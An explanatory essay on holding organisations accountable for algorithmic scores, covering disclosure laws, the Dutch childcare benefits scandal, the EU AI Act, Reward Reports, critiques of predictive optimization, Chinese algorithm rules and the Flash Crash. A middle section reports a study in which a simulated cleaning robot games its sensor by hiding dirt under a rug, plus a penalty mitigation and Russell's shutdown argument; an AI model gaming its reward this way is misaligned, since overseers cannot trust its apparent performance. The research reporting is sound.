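A rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, so some states now require employers to disclose more. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants what scoring software is for and which data it analyses before using it, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Colorado's law goes further by requiring the company to explain in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse decision, what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct their data and have a human reconsider the decision. The Colorado law also bars contracts that would let a developer or employer pass the cost of a discrimination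 claim to someone else. It is due to take effect in January 2027, but a federal court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public authorities can do more damage with a score than most companies, because people can't switch to a different authority. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. The model was trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

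The checks could be ruinous because of how the authority applied the benefit rules. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and failed to pay €200 of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, often over small paperwork mistakes, and fell deep into debt. The country's highest administrative court upheld the authority's approach until October 2019.

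The score therefore explains only part of the harm. It affected whom officials checked, while the repayment rule determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers, so the model didn't flag many of the victims. A fairer model would have spread the ruin more evenly among parents who had made mistakes. Even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged people who had filled in a form wrongly, because it was trained to predict incorrect applications, most of which aren't fraud.

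Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and led the next government. His resignation met Bovens's condition that the actor may face consequences, but the consequences for him were minor.

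The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Tens of thousands have qualified, many after waiting for years.

Article 22 might not have helped these parents, even for the period when it applied. An official looked at each high-scoring application, so the authority could have argued that the decision wasn't solely automated. After the SCHUFA ruling, a parent could reply that the score was itself the decision if officials relied heavily on it. But a score that only selects someone for a check doesn't determine what the official will decide, so the parent would need evidence of what usually happened to people with high scores.

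### An explanation, a review, money or a different system

The table compares what each route offers the person with the score.

| Route | Explanation | Human review | Money | Changed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR claim against the scorer | Yes, on request | Yes | Only if the person proves damage | Only if the current one is unlawful |
| Regulator's fine, as with Uber | Not directly | Not directly | None from the fine | Likely, though Uber says it had already dropped these practices |
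| Discrimination claim, as in Mobley, if it succeeds | Only what comes out as evidence | No | Yes | A court can order it |
| Colorado's law, once enforceable | Within 30 days | Yes, on request | No, since only the state attorney general can enforce it | If the attorney general acts |
| Political inquiry and compensation scheme, as in the Netherlands | Years later | Reassessment of each case | At least €30,000 for recognised victims | The authority abandoned the model and softened the repayment rule |

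An explanation and a review are quick and cheap, and they work best against errors of execution. If a clerk entered Ben's monthly income as his annual income, an explanation that mentions his income will expose the mistake, and a reviewer can correct it. Explanation and review can also help if the model was trained on few self-employed people, provided the reviewer can look at Ben's accounts and overrule the model. But a reviewer who has only the same score and limit will refuse him again.

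Neither an explanation nor a review fixes a bad label. If the lender counts a payment two days late as a missed one, an honest explanation will describe that rule and a careful reviewer will apply it. Ben needs the lender to change what it predicts, which would also help applicants who never complained. A regulator or a court may be able to force that change, but usually only after finding that the system breaks a rule about automation, data or discrimination, and a label doesn't break any of those rules just by being a poor measure of who should get a loan.

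## Recording, testing and limiting the objective before deployment

Ben's lender could have found the fault in its label before refusing anyone if it had written down what the model predicted and why, then compared that with what the lender wanted. Few laws have required companies to do this, but the EU's AI Act will soon require part of it for some systems.

### Writing down what a system optimises

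The Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including software that scores people for credit, screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients. Before such a system goes on the market or into use, its provider (roughly the designer) must prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this must include the system's intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices. The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and explain why the performance measures suit the system.

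Under such a rule, Optum would have had to record the purpose of its health score as "find patients with complex needs" and its objective as "predict next year's costs". It would also have had to justify judging the program by how accurately it predicted costs. Optum could have answered that the whole industry did so, but a reader who saw both statements together might well have asked whether the most expensive patients were the sickest. CarCorp's staff would have had to write down a reason for dividing credit scores at 500, and "word of mouth" would have looked like a weak one.

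These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the date for high-risk systems built into products as 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

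The documentation goes to regulators who ask for it, so Ben can't read it. It also needn't list every label the company considered and rejected. If a hospital buys a score and sets its own cut-off, the designer's file may not contain the reason for that cut-off. Ordinary video feeds and petrol-pricing programs aren't on the high-risk list.

### A record that changes with the system

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a fuller record that designers update after launch. They argue that a description written on launch day goes out of date because people respond to the system. For example, navigation apps in Los Gatos, California, sent drivers down a short cut that became congested once enough of them took it. A description of the apps' predictions would not have included this effect.

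A Reward Report has six parts. The table gives a shortened entry for a fictional hospital that buys a score to set the order in which doctors see emergency patients.

| Part | Entry for the triage score |
|---|---|
| System details | The vendor trained the model. The hospital will use it from 1 March, and the head of emergency medicine answers questions about it. |
| Optimisation intent | Goal: see first the patients whom waiting would harm most. Objective: predict who will be admitted to a ward within 24 hours. Reason: the hospital records this for everyone. Also monitored: collapses in the waiting room, and waiting times by age and language. |
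| Institutional interface | The score takes over part of the triage nurse's job. A nurse can move any patient up the queue, and patients can ask for a second assessment. |
| Implementation | The vendor used log loss and two years of this hospital's records. It will retrain the model every six months. |
| Evaluation | In 10,000 old records, 200 patients needed life-saving treatment within an hour. The score ranked 150 of them as urgent. Of the 50 it missed, 40 went home the same day. |
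| System maintenance | Staff will review the report monthly, and at once if a patient with a low score collapses. Each change goes in a log with its date and reason. |

The figure of 40 shows what is wrong with the objective. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home that evening, so a model that predicts admission gives her a low score. A frail man who can safely wait three hours gets a high score because he'll need a bed. The vendor could replace the label with "needed life-saving treatment within an hour", though staff would first have to record that consistently.

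If the hospital launches the score anyway and a patient with an allergic reaction dies, the head of emergency medicine can't say that nobody could have known. Because the record would help the patient's family, the hospital's lawyers may advise staff to write less. A duty to record therefore works better if a missing entry also counts against the company, as failing to disclose evidence can under the EU's new product liability rules.

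Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The samples show that the template can fit very different systems, but they do not show that designers who fill it in choose better objectives. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion policy paper, presents the reports as meant for regulators as well as designers. In Bovens's terms, a report that nobody can question provides information but not accountability, so the regulator's role matters at least as much as the template.

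### Who should have to prove that a score works

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and would have the company justify using a score at all. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Ben's loan score and Optum's health score both fit this definition, but a map of likely crime locations doesn't, because police use it to choose places rather than individuals.

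The researchers found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and chose eight particularly consequential ones to study. They checked each one for seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student whom the model flags as likely to drop out is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't keep her |
| The label differs from the goal | A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the model predicts who will be arrested |
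| The training data don't match the place of use | Some US courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people |
| Nobody can predict the outcome well | COMPAS, a criminal risk tool with access to 137 inputs, was hardly better than a model with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | A score can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag far more people in one |
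| People can't contest the decision | COMPAS has used incorrect criminal records that defendants couldn't change |
| People respond to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

Arithmetic partly explains the fifth flaw. For example, there might be two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 of the first group and 20 of the second will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 10% of those with a low score do, so a score means the same thing for everyone. These rates produce those totals only if 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second have high scores. The score then wrongly flags 32 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 64%, and 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. Equalising these error rates would make a high score mean different things in the two groups,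 so a person has to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every flaw in every system, 56 combinations in all. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and the organisations that use them should have to show why a particular system isn't harmful, and they supply 27 questions for doing this. The evidence is uneven, though. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, it is partial on all seven flaws, and "partial" can mean that the flaw appeared in a similar product. The researchers reasonably attribute this in part to companies' secrecy, but a gap in the evidence doesn't show that a flaw is present. The abstract of the published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), makes the narrower claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

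One earlier defence of prediction still has some merit. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many decisions need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but the interest rate on a loan changes the borrower's chance of repaying it.

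Johnson and Zhang compare prediction with the rules that officials write by hand, such as giving aid to any household below a certain income. Those rules are crude, and officials seldom test them. This defence of prediction is the harder one to answer, because a company that drops a flawed score still needs some way to decide, and loan officers can be biased and inconsistent too. Wang and colleagues respond that simple formulas often match machine learning, and that officials could test their rules if they chose to. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do other serious harm.

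Later research partly resolves the dispute. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which using predictions to choose individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. If most struggling students attend three schools, for example, a city could help everyone in those schools without scoring individual students.

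*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in which admissions staff at a selective college saw a score from one of two models. Which score they saw had no systematic effect on their decisions. This eases the concern that an arbitrary choice between models decides the outcome of an application. But the result doesn't show that the staff were checking the scores properly, and the paper doesn't settle the questions about the other flaws.

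Placing the burden on the company is reasonable where a decision is serious and people can't go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues would expect less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than of a court that detains people. Ben's lender might have to run a trial. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, recommends judging such systems by what happens when people use them rather than by the accuracy of isolated predictions. As Wang and colleagues suggest, the lender could set a minimum standard and choose at random among the applicants who meet it. It would then see how some of the people its model ranks low manage a loan. The trial would cost money and take at least a year.

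### Adding a limit to the objective

A designer who knows how a system might score well without doing its task can penalise or forbid that behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested this on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so a square covered by a rug scores the same as a clean one.

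A robot that learned from the sensor alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing to the bin. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 points for covering dirt or for still holding a load at the end. Covering a square raises the sensor's count by 1, so with the penalty the robot loses a net 1 point. With a penalty of 0.5, it would still have gained 0.5 points by covering the square.

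| Result in the final run | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Loads delivered to the bin (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |

The sensor couldn't distinguish the two robots. Osei also proves that, in this grid, the rise in the sensor's score equals the number of loads delivered plus the number of penalised events. A designer who forbade those events would therefore know that every point gained was a real delivery. Osei hasn't tested a version that forbids them.

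The result is narrower than it appears in the table. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, later data overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's, so the penalty alone may not have been enough. Osei used one fixed layout and makes no claim about others. The figures also contain one or two small errors. Osei says that the penalised robot abandoned no dirt, but its totals imply that it picked up one load and never delivered it.

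The biggest limitation is that Osei built the loophole and so knew exactly what to penalise. The theorem about omitted attributes applies to whatever the designer hasn't thought of, and a penalty for covering dirt won't protect a cat asleep on the rug. But if the video site's staff have read an internal warning about dieting videos, they already know about the harm. They can cap how many of those videos the feed shows to a child, and will struggle to justify not doing so.

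### A machine that is unsure of the goal

Russell proposes a deeper design change to replace the standard model. The machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do. If its designers forgot to mention something, the machine would treat that thing's value as unknown rather than zero, so it would have a reason to leave it alone or ask.

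Suppose a feed estimates that another dieting video has an even chance of being worth 10 to the viewer or doing her 20 worth of harm. Playing it has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and stopping is worth 0. If the viewer is asked first and always answers correctly, the feed plays the video only when it is good for her, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about what they want, though a machine that was certain of its objective would gain no information from being stopped.

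The value of asking depends on how well the person chooses. Suppose the feed now estimates a 90% chance that the video is good for her. Playing it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If she answers wrongly one time in five, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the feed plays the video without asking. A fourteen-year-old who is becoming ill may well give the wrong answer, and the 90% estimate may also be wrong.

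Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome Russell's change but object that what people want isn't always good. The girl who keeps choosing dieting videos illustrates their objection. They also argue that uncertainty plays an "ad hoc" role in Russell's account. They think a machine should weigh whether a goal is worth pursuing, and that this would explain why it should be uncertain and about what. But they offer a direction for research, not a method, and it would make accountability harder. A company could say that the machine had judged the goal for itself, even though somebody had chosen how it judged.

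In Russell's design, a designer still has to decide what the machine believes at the start, whose preferences count and which behaviour is evidence of them. If the video company treats every minute watched as evidence of what viewers want, it will end up with the same kind of feed as before. Russell also recognises that people's preferences conflict and that a machine might change them to make them easier to satisfy. The machine's uncertainty about preferences may make it more cautious, but it doesn't remove the need to record who made the design choices.

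### Aims that Chinese regulators restrict

A government can also restrict the objective itself. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, bar companies from setting up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must regularly review their algorithms and the results, and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies with the power to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the internet regulator.

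These rules address the video site's objective more directly than the Meta settlement's limits on teenagers' use do. A company could still maximise minutes watched, but it would have to show that this didn't cause addiction, which the rules don't define precisely. The rules specify fines of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000), though officials have stronger powers under other laws. The rules also require algorithms to promote "mainstream" values, so the state can use the power that protects teenagers to influence what everyone reads.

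Time limits in food delivery can get shorter as riders rush to meet them. A former station manager for the delivery company Meituan told the Chinese magazine *Renwu* in 2020 that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from 60 minutes in 2016 to 38 in 2018. Riders who feared penalties rode faster, sometimes through red lights. If a platform sets limits from recorded times, those rushed trips make a shorter limit look feasible.

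In 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm", and to choose moderate targets and relax delivery times. The 2022 rules similarly require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when designing systems for assigning orders. A moderate target helps less if the platform calculates it from rushed trips. Suppose riders typically take 34 minutes at a safe speed and 29 when they rush. If most of last month's trips were rushed, a platform that uses the median time will set a limit of about 29 minutes, and some riders will have to rush again to meet it. An inspector would need accident records as well as delivery times to notice the problem.

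### Trading programs and the Flash Crash

Financial firms have used automated programs with narrow targets for decades, so their regulators have had more time to decide who must restrain such programs. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company used one to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies, to protect itself against falling share prices. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report that staff of the two US market regulators published that September, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

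Trading volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb. On a calm day, heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began selling them quickly to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If the firms that traded those contracts then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. The actual program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, using human traders and programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

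The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The fall stopped after the exchange's safeguard paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The program wasn't the only cause. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the exchange objected that the sale was a small part of the day's trading. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. But a person chose the program's 9% target and left price out of it, and the company had previously sold the same amount more carefully.

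US regulators proposed a market-access rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. They applied it to brokers, the firms whose connections carry orders to the stock exchanges, because the broker is the last party able to stop an order. A broker must check each order before it reaches the exchange and block any that would exceed a customer's credit limit or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally control these checks itself, even if a customer wrote the trading program, and the broker's chief executive must certify them every year.

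The market-access rule covers shares and other securities, so it wouldn't have applied to the E-Mini sale. Similar checks might not have stopped the sale either, because the program split it into many orders that could each look normal. A limit on price or on total sales over a few minutes would have been more likely to stop it. Checks on individual orders are better at catching malfunctions than at catching a badly chosen target.

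Knight Capital, a large American broker, had such a malfunction on 1 August 2012, after a technician failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. The commission didn't have to show that anyone at Knight had intended or foreseen those trades, only that the firm's controls and procedures were inadequate.
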